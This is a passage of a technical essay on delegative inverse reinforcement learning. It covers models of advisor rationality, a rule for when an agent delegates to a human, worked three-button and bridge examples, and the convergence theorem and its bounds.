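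The softmax model also treats the advisor as knowing the exact value of every action and then failing to act on it. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), the person applies softmax to her own estimates, which approach the true values over time. This describes someone new to a job more naturally. Early on, though, her most likely action may be wrong, so she isn't yet β-rational.

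### Adjusting the model or the advisor

One possible repair is to keep softmax and let β vary. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) do this in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, where they train language models on people's comparisons of pairs of responses. A second language model estimates the probability that a bias influenced each comparison, and β falls as this estimate rises.

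Lowering β for every answer to a question would only make the agent learn the wrong preference more slowly. Horter and colleagues avoid this by basing β on the answer each person chose, so two people who faced the same question can receive different values. Suppose three people give a biased answer and each receive a β of 0.2, while a fourth gives the unbiased answer and receives 0.9. The three have a combined weight of 0.6, so the fourth person's answer outweighs theirs.

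The trained models favoured unbiased answers more often, even when three in four training labels were biased. But the researchers simulated those labels, so the experiment doesn't test how well a varying β describes people. The method also moves the difficult assumption to the second model, which must already recognise which answers are mistakes. That is plausible for an error in probability, but much less so for the owner's refund letters, where the agent delegates because it doesn't know what counts as a mistake.

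A designer can also try to change the advisor. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments that steer people towards the preference model the learning algorithm assumes. In one experiment, the model correctly predicted a significantly larger share of preferences in the influenced group than in a control group. Training might therefore make an advisor easier to interpret, but it risks teaching her to answer by the designer's formula, so that the agent learns the formula instead of her values.

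### Declaring only a bound on the advisor's losses

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) have the designer declare, for each demonstrator, an upper bound on how far that person's overall performance falls short of the best possible. They assume nothing about how often people make particular errors. Each bound is a linear constraint on the reward function, and the algorithm keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their bounds.

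Bounding the owner's average loss allows for systematic bias, but it leads to weaker conclusions. Suppose she refunds 40% of similar letters, and the designer declares that her choices lose at most 0.05 of reward per letter on average. If refunding were better by δ, she would lose 0.6δ per letter on average, so δ could be at most 0.083. If refusing were better by δ, she would lose 0.4δ, so δ could be at most 0.125. The agent learns that neither choice is much better than the other, whereas an agent using a β-rational model would conclude that refusing is optimal.

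Several people with different weaknesses can narrow the set considerably. Kim and colleagues tested this in a simulated 20 × 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and ignored the rest. They scored the truly optimal behaviour under the learned reward function and measured how far it fell short of the best possible score, so zero is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method, which assumes softmax-like behaviour, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The typical demonstrator does the wrong thing at most shortcuts, so a method that learns from frequent behaviour infers the wrong reward function.

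The simulation suits the new method because the simulated demonstrators have the kind of ignorance that softmax handles badly. The guarantees also require every declared bound to be true. A bound that is too tight can exclude the right reward function, while a loose one may exclude very little. The theorem that covers groups without a near-optimal member needs some bounds to be nearly exact. The researchers acknowledge that designers may not know these numbers, and suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking performance on validation data. Even correct bounds don't rule out a reward function that gives every action the same score, so the algorithm chooses, from the remaining reward functions, one under which the demonstrators do much better than a baseline policy known to be poor.

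Using such bounds for delegation raises two more problems. First, the method needs to know how often each person takes each action in each state over a whole course of behaviour, but a delegating agent sees the advisor's choices only in the rounds it delegates. Second, a bound on average loss protects little against traps. An advisor who makes frequent small mistakes can have the same average loss, 0.05, as one who acts perfectly except for a 5% chance of losing everything. If the environment may contain traps, the designer needs a separate assumption that the advisor avoids them.

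## Deciding when to delegate and learning from the answer

An agent that can delegate needs a rule for when to do so and a way to learn from what the advisor does. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives both in Lemma A, a step in the proof of the main theorem. The lemma applies to a finite list of N hypotheses, in each of which the advisor is strictly β-rational.

### The procedure

1. Give each of the N hypotheses a probability of 1/N.
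2. Compute the expected loss of each action. This is V − Q(a), averaged over the hypotheses by their current probabilities.
3. If the smallest expected loss is below 1/(β t^(1/3)), take that action. Otherwise delegate.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule on everything observed in the round, including the advisor's action if there was one.
5. Discard every hypothesis whose probability is t^(−1/3) or less, rescale the others so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

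The time scale t must be greater than N³, because otherwise the starting probabilities would already be below the cutoff in step 5. If the agent observes something that every remaining hypothesis rules out, it resets to equal probabilities. The essay calls this reset arbitrary.

The threshold in step 3 contains β because delegating to a careful advisor loses little. If there are |A| actions, a β-rational advisor loses on average at most |A|/(eβ) of the value per choice. The factor t^(1/3) balances the total loss from acting alone against the total loss from delegating. The agent acts alone in most of the roughly t rounds that matter and expects to lose less than the threshold in each, which adds up to at most about t^(2/3)/β. It also delegates up to about t^(2/3) times, losing around 1/β each time, which adds up to about the same amount. With a lower threshold, the agent would lose less when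 acting alone but delegate more often. Both totals vanish only if β grows faster than t^(2/3), which is the condition in the theorem.

### The three buttons, with numbers

The essay describes how an agent would handle the three-button example but doesn't calculate the figures. The calculation below applies the procedure with t = 1,000, β = 1,000 and a softmax advisor. With these values, the agent acts alone only if its expected loss is below 0.0001, and it discards hypotheses with a probability of 10% or less.

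Pressing the idle button once loses about 0.001 of the value, and pressing the fatal one loses nearly all of it. The advisor therefore presses the idle button about 0.37 times as often as the good one, so she presses the good button 73% of the time and the idle button 27%. She presses the fatal button with probability about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

At the start, each button is fatal in two of the six hypotheses, so every action has an expected loss of about one third, and the agent delegates. Suppose the advisor presses blue. This eliminates the two hypotheses in which blue is fatal, leaving a 73% chance that blue is good and a 27% chance that it is idle. Pressing blue would now be safe, but it would still have an expected loss of 0.00027, so the agent delegates again.

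If the advisor presses blue a second time, the probability that blue is idle falls to 12%. This is split between two hypotheses at 6% each, since either red or green could be the fatal button. The agent discards both. Blue is good under every remaining hypothesis, so the agent presses it from then on, and the blank screen gives it no further evidence that could change its choice. Without step 5, the expected loss of pressing blue would have been 0.00012, and the agent would have asked a third time.

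If the advisor instead presses green the second time, red must be the fatal button. Two equally likely hypotheses remain, and the agent continues to delegate. From then on, only the difference between the number of blue presses and the number of green presses matters.

| Lead of one button over the other | Probability that the leading button is idle | Expected loss of pressing it | Agent's decision |
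|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.00050 | delegate |
| 1 | 27% | 0.00027 | delegate |
| 2 | 12% | 0.00012 | delegate |
| 3 | 4.8% | 0.00005 | press it |

A lead of two makes the agent 88% sure, but it ends delegation only if the first two answers agree, because the cutoff applies to each hypothesis separately. When two hypotheses share the remaining 12%, both fall below the cutoff, but a single hypothesis with 12% stays above it. A designer who lists many slight variants of one idea therefore makes the whole idea easier to discard.

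The first two answers agree 61% of the time. Across all cases, the agent delegates 4.3 times on average and settles on the idle button 9% of the time. Its expected utility is about 0.91.

The agent acts only when it expects to lose less than 0.0001, but the risk is still 9% because the expected loss in step 2 assumes perfect play afterwards, while this agent repeats its mistake in every later round. A loss of 0.0001 in each of a thousand rounds adds up to 0.1. The risk shrinks as t grows. With t and β both at 1,000,000, the cutoff is 1%, delegation ends after four equal answers or a lead of five, and the agent settles on the idle button about 1% of the time.

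These probabilities also depend on the model of the advisor. If her true β were 300 while the agent assumed 1,000, two equal answers would be wrong 35% of the time instead of 12%. The calculation also assumes that her answers are independent. An advisor who has confused two labels will press the same wrong button again, so her second answer adds no information. Lemma A doesn't cover her, since her most likely action is a mistake and she is not β-rational. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an advisor with correlated errors among its limiting cases and recommends suppressing repeated queries to such an advisor.

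### Why the answers are informative

The proof has to show that the agent won't go on delegating without learning anything. If all the remaining hypotheses predicted the same behaviour from the advisor, they would agree on her most likely action. A β-rational advisor's most likely action is always optimal, so this action would be optimal under every hypothesis and have an expected loss of zero. The agent would take it instead of delegating. So whenever the agent delegates, some of its hypotheses disagree about what the advisor will do, and her answer shifts the odds between them.

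The agent's uncertainty can be measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. With six equally likely hypotheses, the agent starts with 2.58 bits of uncertainty, and the advisor's first answer removes 0.74 bits on average. The proof guarantees a much smaller reduction per delegation, of at least some constant times t^(−2/3). Since the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, the expected number of delegations is still at most a constant times t^(2/3).

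The constant is large. For six hypotheses, three actions and t = 1,000, the formula in the proof gives an upper limit of about 32,000 delegations, far more than the number of rounds that matter. The actual average is 4.3. The limit falls below t only when t exceeds about 34 million. The limit shows that delegation eventually becomes rare, but a designer can't use it to estimate how often the agent will interrupt someone.

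### The danger in discarding hypotheses

The information argument also explains step 5. Suppose blue is fatal under one hypothesis, which has a probability of one in a thousand, and good under all the others. The expected loss of pressing blue is 0.001, ten times the threshold, so the agent would delegate. But it would nearly always get the answer it expected, so it would learn very little on average. An agent that kept every such hypothesis could spend a long time asking about unlikely dangers. Kosoy's 2019 algorithm has a similar step, which Kosoy explains as a way to let the agent take calculated risks.

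The agent risks discarding the truth, with probability at most N − 1 times the cutoff. In the example with t = 1,000, this bound is 50%, but the actual probability is 9%, the same as the chance of settling on the idle button.

This is tolerable when the agent risks pressing an idle button, but much less so when a button may be a trap. If other evidence left a 9% chance that blue was fatal, step 5 would discard that possibility and the agent would treat blue as safe, even though the expected loss was 900 times the threshold. This can't happen in the three-button example, because one press by the advisor makes it almost certain that a button isn't fatal. In an environment where a press is weaker evidence and t is moderate, a designer should use a much lower cutoff for hypotheses about traps and accept more delegation.

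### Uncertainty that doesn't affect the decision

The agent stops delegating once it knows what to do, even if it hasn't identified the universe. After two blue answers, it still doesn't know whether red or green is fatal. Another delegation might settle this, because an advisor who pressed green would reveal that red is fatal, but blue would be the best choice either way.

Many rules for deciding when to ask measure uncertainty rather than whether an answer could improve the decision, so they ask at the wrong times. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* points out that a situation with noisy rewards can look very uncertain even when every plausible model recommends the same action. A query there can't improve the decision. The best action may also be obvious in an unfamiliar situation and unclear in a familiar one.

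Plaut and colleagues' agent mostly follows a default algorithm and asks for help when the current state is unfamiliar, meaning far from those it has seen before. This will produce some unnecessary questions, but it requires only a measure of distance between states. They observe that Kosoy's 2019 method has to compute a Bayesian posterior, which is intractable without strong assumptions. The same objection applies to Lemma A, which has to update every hypothesis after every round and calculate the value of each action under each hypothesis.

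### Comparison with other rules

The three-button example allows a direct comparison between Lemma A and some alternatives, again with t and β at 1,000.

| Rule | Average number of delegations | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Never delegate | 0 | 0.33 |
| Always delegate | every round | 0.73 |
| Delegate once, then copy the answer | 1 | 0.73 |
| Lemma A | 4.3 | 0.91 |
| Bayes-optimal policy | 15 | 0.995 |

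An agent that never delegates can only guess, but occasional help isn't enough in general either, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows. In its setting, each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these chances. Without further assumptions, any algorithm either queries the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes, both the regret and the rate of queries can go to zero. The finite list of hypotheses in Lemma A similarly limits how many ways the advisor might behave.

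An agent that always delegates is safer, but it keeps repeating the advisor's mistakes forever. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study the related case of a robot that follows orders. They show that when the human is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on them can always do better than one that just obeys. They also find that the robot does worse if it is wrong about what she cares about or how rational she is.

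How much a wrong model matters depends on the kind of error. If the advisor's β is 300 but the agent assumes 1,000, always delegating earns 0.57 and Lemma A still earns about 0.68, because following the majority of her answers is better than following a single one. But if a systematic bias makes her press the idle button 60% of the time and the good one 40%, always delegating earns 0.40 and Lemma A earns only 0.27, because the agent usually concludes that she wants the idle button. A designer who suspects such a bias has a good reason to prefer an agent that obeys.

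The Bayes-optimal policy maximises expected utility under the agent's prior, taking into account how each answer could improve later decisions. In the example, it delegates until one button leads by seven, though waiting for a lead of eight is almost as good. It delegates this often because each delegation loses only about a quarter of one round's reward, while settling on the idle button loses the reward in every later round. It settles on the wrong button about one time in a thousand.

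According to *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, if any metapolicy learns a countable set of universes, the Bayes-optimal one does too, as long as the prior gives each universe a positive probability. Lemma A's rule is therefore best understood as a proof that learning is possible, and a designer has no reason to copy its thresholds exactly. The Bayes-optimal policy is usually hard to compute, however. In the three-button example, the lead of one button over the other summarises nearly everything the agent needs to know, but most problems have no such summary, so the agent would have to plan over all possible future histories and the beliefs it would hold after each.

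An agent that considers only the current round delegates once and then copies the answer. For a single decision, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the optimal rule, which is to defer when the agent's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus a penalty for asking. After the advisor has pressed blue once, she and an agent that copies her would each be wrong 27% of the time, so under this rule even the smallest penalty is enough for the agent to stop asking. The rule doesn't include the benefit of a second answer in all later rounds. The survey cautions that using such rules over a sequence of decisions requires additional justification.

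### Charging for each delegation

So far, the example has included only the reward lost through the advisor's poor choices, not any charge for her time. The following table includes that charge, where 1 equals the reward from one press of the good button.

| Charge per delegation | Lead at which the Bayes-optimal agent stops | Average number of delegations | Expected utility | Expected utility with Lemma A's rule |
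|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 15 | 0.995 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 6 | 13 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 4 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| 400 | never delegates | 0 | 0.33 | −0.82 |

A penalty of 1 for asking hardly changes the agent's behaviour, because it is small compared with a thousand rounds of reward. At 100, the agent should ask once to avoid the fatal button, but not again to distinguish the good button from the idle one. Above about 397, the Bayes-optimal agent guesses, accepting a one-in-three chance of pressing the fatal button. Guessing is then the correct answer to the problem as written, but a designer who sees it should check whether the reward function reflects how bad the fatal button is.

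Lemma A's rule does not depend on the charge, so the agent asks as often as before and its utility can become negative. Always delegating is even worse, giving negative utility at any charge above 0.73. The theorem still holds with a fixed charge, because the number of delegations grows more slowly than t and the total charge becomes a negligible share of utility in the long run. With a fixed time scale, the designer should include the charge in the decision to delegate.

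*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) calculates when a robot should attempt a repair and when it should ask a person for help. A repair carries a penalty of 1, plus 10 if it is wrong, and a question carries a penalty of 3. The calculation allows for answers that are wrong or don't help. If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the expected penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so it should ask. At 80% the penalties are 3.0 and 4.8, so it should act. The break-even point is 59%. It rises to 82% if the penalty for a question is 1 and falls to 24% if it is 6. If it is 10, the robot should never ask. These percentages refer to the robot's own accuracy, so a robot that is often wrong should ask even about a failure that a better diagnostic system might diagnose easily.

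The robot eventually finds out whether its repair worked, whereas a delegating agent sees no reward. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes a closer parallel. An agent labels a stream of user queries and can either guess or take a penalty to ask an expert. It learns the correct label only when it asks, and never sees the reward for a guess. Suppose a correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores −10 and asking scores −1. If only the current query mattered, the agent should guess only when it is more than 82% sure. But the expert's answer also provides a labelled example for similar queries later, so asking early can be worthwhile even when the agent is surer than that.

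In practice, the charge often includes the cost of waiting. Lemma A assumes that the advisor acts within the round, but the bureau's owner may take hours to reply. In the meantime, the assistant could search old correspondence for a similar case. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses an agent that can search for a missing piece of information or ask a person for it. A successful search saves the fee for an answer and the expected cost of waiting. Before asking, the agent compares the cost of one more search with this saving multiplied by the chance of success. Suppose the fee is 2, the owner usually takes four hours to reply, and each hour of waiting costs 0.5. A successful search then saves 4, so a search that costs 1 is worthwhile if it has more than a 25% chance of success.

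The optimal agent in this model only has to track how many searches have failed and whether it has already asked. It searches until a certain number have failed, then asks. If the fee is small, it asks immediately and keeps searching while it waits for the answer.

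## What the convergence theorem guarantees

Lemma A applies only to a finite list of hypotheses. The main theorem of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to infinite lists. Take any countable list of universes, and give each one an advisor who is β-rational in it, where β grows faster than t^(2/3). The list is then learnable. This means that there is a single metapolicy for which

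(best possible expected utility) − (agent's expected utility) → 0 as t → ∞

in every universe on the list, although nobody tells the agent which universe it is in.

The environments may contain traps and may depend on the whole history, and the agent gets one attempt without resets. Letting the agent delegate doesn't raise the best possible expected utility, because the advisor can only take actions the agent could have taken itself. The theorem also allows for some corruption of the advisor, which the calculations below leave out. A revised treatment, *Improved formalism for corruption in DIRL*, keeps the same condition on β.

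The guarantee limits the risk of disaster only indirectly. An agent that enters a trap early loses nearly all its utility, so an expected loss of 0.1 still allows a 10% chance of disaster. The theorem implies that this chance goes to zero as t grows, but a designer has to look at the proof to find out how large t must be.

### How the losses add up

The proof begins by splitting a policy's total expected loss into losses from single rounds. As before, V − Q(a) is the value lost by taking action a once and then acting perfectly. The total is the sum of these losses, with the loss in round n weighted by exp(−n/t). For example, pressing the idle button once loses about 1/t. The weights add up to about t, so an agent that presses it in every round loses about 1, which is the whole utility.

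In the rounds where the agent acts alone, Lemma A's threshold of 1/(βt^(1/3)) limits the total loss to about t^(2/3)/β.

When the agent delegates, the loss comes from the advisor's mistakes. The probability that she takes a given action that loses x is at most exp(−βx), so that action adds at most x · exp(−βx) to the expected loss. This product is at most 1/(eβ), which it reaches when x is 1/β. Smaller mistakes do little harm, and she rarely makes larger ones. Summed over the |A| available actions, her expected loss is at most |A|/(eβ) per delegation.

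The remaining step is to bound the number of delegations. The agent starts with an uncertainty of ln N, and each delegation reduces it on average by an amount that depends on how much the hypotheses' predictions of the advisor's behaviour differ. Each hypothesis gives a ratio of an action's probability to that of the advisor's most likely action. When the agent delegates, every action has an expected loss of at least 1/(βt^(1/3)), so this ratio, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most 1 − 0.63/t^(1/3) for every action. If all the hypotheses predicted the same behaviour, the average ratio for her most likely action would be exactly 1, so their predictions must differ by an amount of order t^(−1/3).

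The information in an answer grows with the square of this difference. The same is true of coins. Distinguishing a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes about a hundred times as many tosses as distinguishing it from one that lands heads 60% of the time. So a delegation removes at least a constant times t^(−2/3) of uncertainty on average, and the expected number of delegations is at most

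8|A|² · ln N · t^(2/3) / (1 − 1/e)²

This argument assumes that the true hypothesis stays on the list, but the agent may discard it. Kosoy therefore analyses an imaginary agent that follows the same rule but learns the truth when the real agent would discard it. The two agents behave differently with probability at most (N − 1)/t^(1/3). Utility lies between 0 and 1, so the real agent's expected utility is at most that much lower than the imaginary agent's.

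### Where the exponent 2/3 comes from

If the designer replaces t^(1/3) in the threshold with another power, t^(1/x), and adjusts the cutoff for discarding hypotheses to match, the agent loses at most about t^(1−1/x)/β by acting alone. It also delegates up to about t^(2/x) times and loses around 1/β each time.

| Threshold for acting alone | Loss from acting alone | Loss from delegating | β must grow faster than |
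|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(βt^(1/2)) | t^(1/2)/β | t/β | t |
| 1/(βt^(1/3)) | t^(2/3)/β | t^(2/3)/β | t^(2/3) |
| 1/(βt^(1/4)) | t^(3/4)/β | t^(1/2)/β | t^(3/4) |

The larger of the two losses determines how fast β must grow. The two losses are equal when 1 − 1/x = 2/x, which gives x = 3. Any other threshold would reduce one loss but increase the other, so the theorem would require a more careful advisor.

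The calculation shows that 2/3 is the best exponent for this proof, but a better proof might lower it. In the three-button example, a softmax advisor presses the good button exp(β/t) times as often as the idle one. When β is much smaller than t, the agent needs on the order of (t/β)² answers to tell the two apart. It loses about half a round's reward per answer, or 1/(2t) of the utility, so the total loss is of order t/β². This vanishes whenever β grows faster than t^(1/2). If β grows more slowly, the agent can delegate in all of the roughly t rounds that matter and still not know which button is good, so no proof could lower the exponent below 1/2 for all lists of universes.

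### The bound in numbers

Adding up the three sources of loss gives a limit on the agent's loss, averaged over the N hypotheses:

[ 1 + 1/t + 8|A|³ · ln N / (e(1 − 1/e)²) ] · t^(2/3)/β + (N − 1)/t^(1/3)

With three actions and six hypotheses, the agent delegates at most about 323t^(2/3) times on average. Its average loss is at most about 357t^(2/3)/β + 5/t^(1/3). If β = t, this bound simplifies to about 362/t^(1/3).

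No agent can lose more than 1, so the limit is informative only when it is below 1. With β = t, the limit falls below 0.1 when t reaches about 5 × 10¹⁰. At 5,000 letters a year, the translation bureau would need almost ten million years to answer that many.

The three-button example shows how much better the agent can do in practice. The actual figures below come from following Lemma A's rule with a softmax advisor and β = t.

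| t | Limit on delegations | Actual average | Limit on loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 4.3 | 36 | 0.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 million | 10 | 3.6 | 0.01 |
| 5 × 10¹⁰ | 4.4 billion | 19 | 0.098 | 0.00014 |

The limits are so loose mainly because the proof guarantees very little information from each answer. When t is 1,000, it guarantees only 0.00008 bits per delegation, whereas the first answer actually provides 0.74 bits.

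But some problems do require many delegations. With the same three buttons and t at 1,000,000, but β at t^0.7 (about 15,800), the advisor presses the idle button 98.4% as often as the good one, so each answer is only slightly better than a coin toss. The agent then needs about 36,000 answers on average to be 99% sure which button is good. Because the proof has to cover cases like this one as well as the easy ones, a limit of order t^(2/3) is not absurd.

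The required time scale also depends heavily on how quickly β grows. If β is 3.5t, which matches the rough estimate from laboratory data on choices between two buttons, the loss limit falls below 0.1 when t is about 1.2 billion. If β is t^(3/4), which still satisfies the theorem's conditions, t has to exceed 10⁴². Even with a perfect advisor, the agent might discard the true hypothesis, so the limit would be 5/t^(1/3), which reaches 0.1 when t is 125,000.

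Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, summarises the result as regret of order n^(2/3) over n rounds. As is usual, this regret is computed from total rewards, not the average per round. A loss of 362/t^(1/3) over roughly t rounds is worth about 362t^(2/3) single rewards, so the two statements agree if β grows at least in proportion to t. If β grows only as t^(3/4), the same calculation gives regret of order t^(11/12), only slightly better than linear.

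All these limits apply to the average loss over the hypotheses. The loss in one particular universe can be up to N times the average, as Kosoy also notes about the 2019 result. This difference hardly matters in the three-button example, because the six hypotheses differ only in which colour has which role. For a less symmetrical list of six, the designer should multiply the loss limit by six, and t must then be about 10¹³ before the limit falls below 0.1 in every universe.

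### Longer lists

In the bound, the limit on delegations grows slowly as hypotheses are added, because it depends on ln N, where N is the number of hypotheses. The limit on the loss from discarding the true hypothesis depends on N itself.

*The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, an overview of the theorem's research programme, contains an example that illustrates both effects. An agent has to enter a binary password and gets no reward until the whole password is right. With 20 digits there are about a million possible passwords, and an agent without help needs around half a million attempts on average. An advisor who knows the password can show it to the agent in 20 rounds. That saving is the reason to measure delegations by ln N. But Lemma A's procedure requires t to be greater than N³, about 10¹⁸ here, because otherwise the agent would start by discarding every hypothesis.

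For an infinite list, the proof uses the result that a countable list of universes is learnable if every finite part of it is (Proposition 2 of *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The metapolicy for the whole list combines a sequence of metapolicies, where the first learns the first universe, the second learns the first two, and so on. The nth takes over once t is large enough for it to come within 1/(n+1) of the best possible utility in all n universes it covers. Every universe has a finite place on the list, so the combined metapolicy covers it from some t onwards, and the loss in that universe goes to zero.

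With three actions and β = t, the bound above guarantees this for the first ten universes when t is about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, and for the first hundred when t is about 10²¹. These are upper limits, and the agent may well learn much sooner. But the theorem gives no single rate for an infinite list, so however large t is, the agent may do badly in some universes further down the list.

### What the prior has to contain

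A Bayes-optimal agent learns every learnable list that its prior covers (Proposition 1 in the same essay), so a designer doesn't need to build this combination of policies.

The proof compares average losses under the prior. Some metapolicy learns the list. For large t, it is close to optimal in a finite set of universes that together hold almost all of the prior probability, so its average loss is small. The Bayes-optimal agent has the highest average utility by definition, so its average loss is no larger. No universe can have a negative loss, so each universe's loss times its prior probability is at most the average loss. If the average loss is 0.01, a universe with prior probability 1/6 has a loss of at most 0.06.

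An average loss of 0.01 doesn't limit the loss in a universe with a prior probability of one in a million. The average would have to fall below 0.0000001 before this argument limited the loss there to 0.1. Some universes must have very small probabilities, since an infinite list can't have equal ones. How the designer distributes the probability affects the time scale at which the guarantee becomes useful, but not its limit. The designer should give more probability to universes that there is good reason to take seriously.

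A very broad prior may also include hostile hypotheses, which predict accurately for a long time and then mislead the agent at a critical moment. Kosoy expects delegation to give some protection, because the theorem holds for any prior. She leaves open how much damage an adversary could do by controlling part of the prior and slowing convergence.

### Why the policy has to depend on the time scale

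The theorem provides a metapolicy, which is a family of policies with one for each time scale t, rather than a single policy that works at every time scale. Everitt argued that an agent relying on a softmax advisor must have linear regret. Kosoy replied that this holds only for a fixed policy, because a metapolicy's risk of entering a trap can shrink as t grows. If the risk is 10% at a time scale of 1,000 rounds and 1% at a million, the expected loss rises from 100 rounds of reward to 10,000 but falls from 10% to 1% of the total.

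A single policy can have linear regret even without traps or uncertainty. Suppose the bureau can build its reputation through unpaid work and then, once only, start charging. It then earns a reward of 1 per round for as many rounds as it worked unpaid, and nothing afterwards. Over T rounds, the best plan is to start charging halfway through and earn T/2. A fixed policy that starts charging after n rounds earns only n, however large T becomes, and one that never starts charging earns nothing. Every fixed policy therefore has linear regret. A metapolicy avoids the problem because each of its members can start charging at a different time. With exponential discounting, the best time is after about 0.69t rounds.

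This is why *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines learnability through metapolicies. A list of one universe is always learnable in this sense, even if no fixed policy has sublinear regret in that universe.

The guarantee doesn't carry over to a longer deployment than the agent was designed for. In the three-button example, an agent that follows Lemma A's rule with t and β set to 1,000 has a 9% chance of settling on the idle button. If its owner later keeps it running for a million rounds, the chance is still 9%, because the agent has stopped delegating and the blank screen gives it no reason to start again. An agent designed for a million rounds would have delegated more at the beginning and reduced the chance to 1%. Kosoy acknowledges the same limitation in the 2019 algorithm, whose parameters the designer must adjust to the intended discount. The designer should therefore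 choose t for the longest period over which the agent may plausibly run, or restart delegation when the period changes.

### Computation, and universes missing from the list

The theorem shows that a suitable metapolicy exists but gives no efficient way to compute it. The appendix to the 2017 essay proves that an agent also learns the list if its average utility under the prior approaches the Bayes-optimal level as t grows, so exact Bayes-optimality isn't necessary. But even approximate optimality is hard to compute for rich classes of environments. *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023* lists computational limits as the first key problem of the research programme. Efficient methods are known only for narrow cases, such as Markov decision processes with few states.

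Limited computing power also forces a designer to shorten the list of universes, and the theorem guarantees nothing if the true one is missing. Learning theorists have a well-developed account of what a learner can achieve in that case, but mostly for tasks that don't require planning ahead, such as classification. According to the 2023 overview, much less is known about reinforcement learning.

The problem is worse when the environment contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice in the same way, neither simulation finishes. An advisor can create a similar difficulty because each hypothesis includes her policy. If she chooses her answers partly by predicting what the agent will conclude from them, the agent has to simulate someone who is simulating it.

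A missing hypothesis can cause lasting harm. Suppose blue is the good button and green is idle, but they swap roles after 500 rounds, and none of the agent's six hypotheses allows for a swap. By then, the agent has settled on blue and discarded every hypothesis in which green is good, so it keeps pressing the wrong button. Making it delegate again wouldn't help. The advisor would now press green most of the time, but under the remaining hypotheses, pressing green is a fairly common mistake. The designer has to include hypotheses in which the buttons swap roles from the start, and the agent will then need to keep delegating for longer.

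## Advisors who are mistaken about the world or corrupted

The convergence theorem assumes that the advisor is β-rational in the true environment, so in effect she already knows how the world works. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls this assumption unrealistic but explains that it can't simply be dropped, because no method can guarantee a good result if neither the agent nor the advisor knows which action leads into a trap. The essay therefore changes the standard and compares the agent with the best anyone could do using the advisor's knowledge.

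### Advisors with uncertain beliefs

Corollary 1 describes each possible advisor by a reward function and a probability for each environment on a countable list. These probabilities combine the environments into a single average environment. Its prediction of the next observation weights each environment by the advisor's initial probability for it, multiplied by the probability that environment gave to the history so far. Someone who updated the initial probabilities by Bayes' rule would make the same prediction. The advisor has to be β-rational in this average environment, with β growing faster than t^(2/3), but doesn't have to be β-rational in the true one.

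The agent's prior covers pairs of an advisor and an environment. It has to give every advisor a positive probability and treat her beliefs as calibrated. If an advisor gives some environment a probability of 0.9, then the agent, on the assumption that she is the real advisor, must also give it 0.9. For a Bayes-optimal agent with such a prior,

(best expected utility by the advisor's beliefs) − (agent's expected utility by the advisor's beliefs) → 0 as t → ∞

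whichever advisor on the list is the real one.

The proof is short because expected utility in the average environment equals the average of the expected utilities in the separate environments. With a calibrated prior, the agent faces the same problem as if its hypotheses were the average environments, each with an advisor who is β-rational in it. The main theorem already covers that problem.

For example, suppose an agent has one chance to cross an old bridge. If the bridge holds, every later round gives a reward of 1. If it collapses, the agent gets 0 forever. While the agent stays on the near bank, it gets 0.5 per round. The advisor thinks the bridge will hold with probability 0.9.

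| Policy | Utility if the bridge holds | Utility if it collapses | Expected utility by her beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Stay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Know the truth in advance | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

The agent doesn't know how she values the two banks, so it delegates. By her beliefs, staying loses 0.4. If β is 100, she stays at most exp(−40), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, times as often as she crosses. She crosses, and the agent achieves an expected utility of 0.9, the best available by her beliefs. If the bridge then collapses, the agent gets 0 when it could have had 0.5. A longer time scale does not reduce this loss. The corollary still holds because it concerns expected utility under her probabilities, not the actual outcome.

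Corollary 2 gives a stronger guarantee under the extra condition that an agent could learn a certain set of universes without an advisor. Each universe in the set pairs the advisor's reward function with an environment to which she gives a positive probability. Under this condition, the delegating agent's loss goes to zero in every universe in the set, not just on average.

The bridge doesn't meet this condition. An agent that crosses with probability p loses 0.5(1 − p) if the bridge holds and 0.5p if it collapses, so it loses at least 0.25 in one of the two worlds. But suppose the bridge spans a shallow stream, and an agent that falls in can climb back to the near bank after one round without reward. The agent can cross, see what happens and choose correctly from then on. With t at 1,000, this loses about 0.0005 if the bridge collapses. A one-round inspection that is always right would have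 a similar effect, even if a collapse were fatal.

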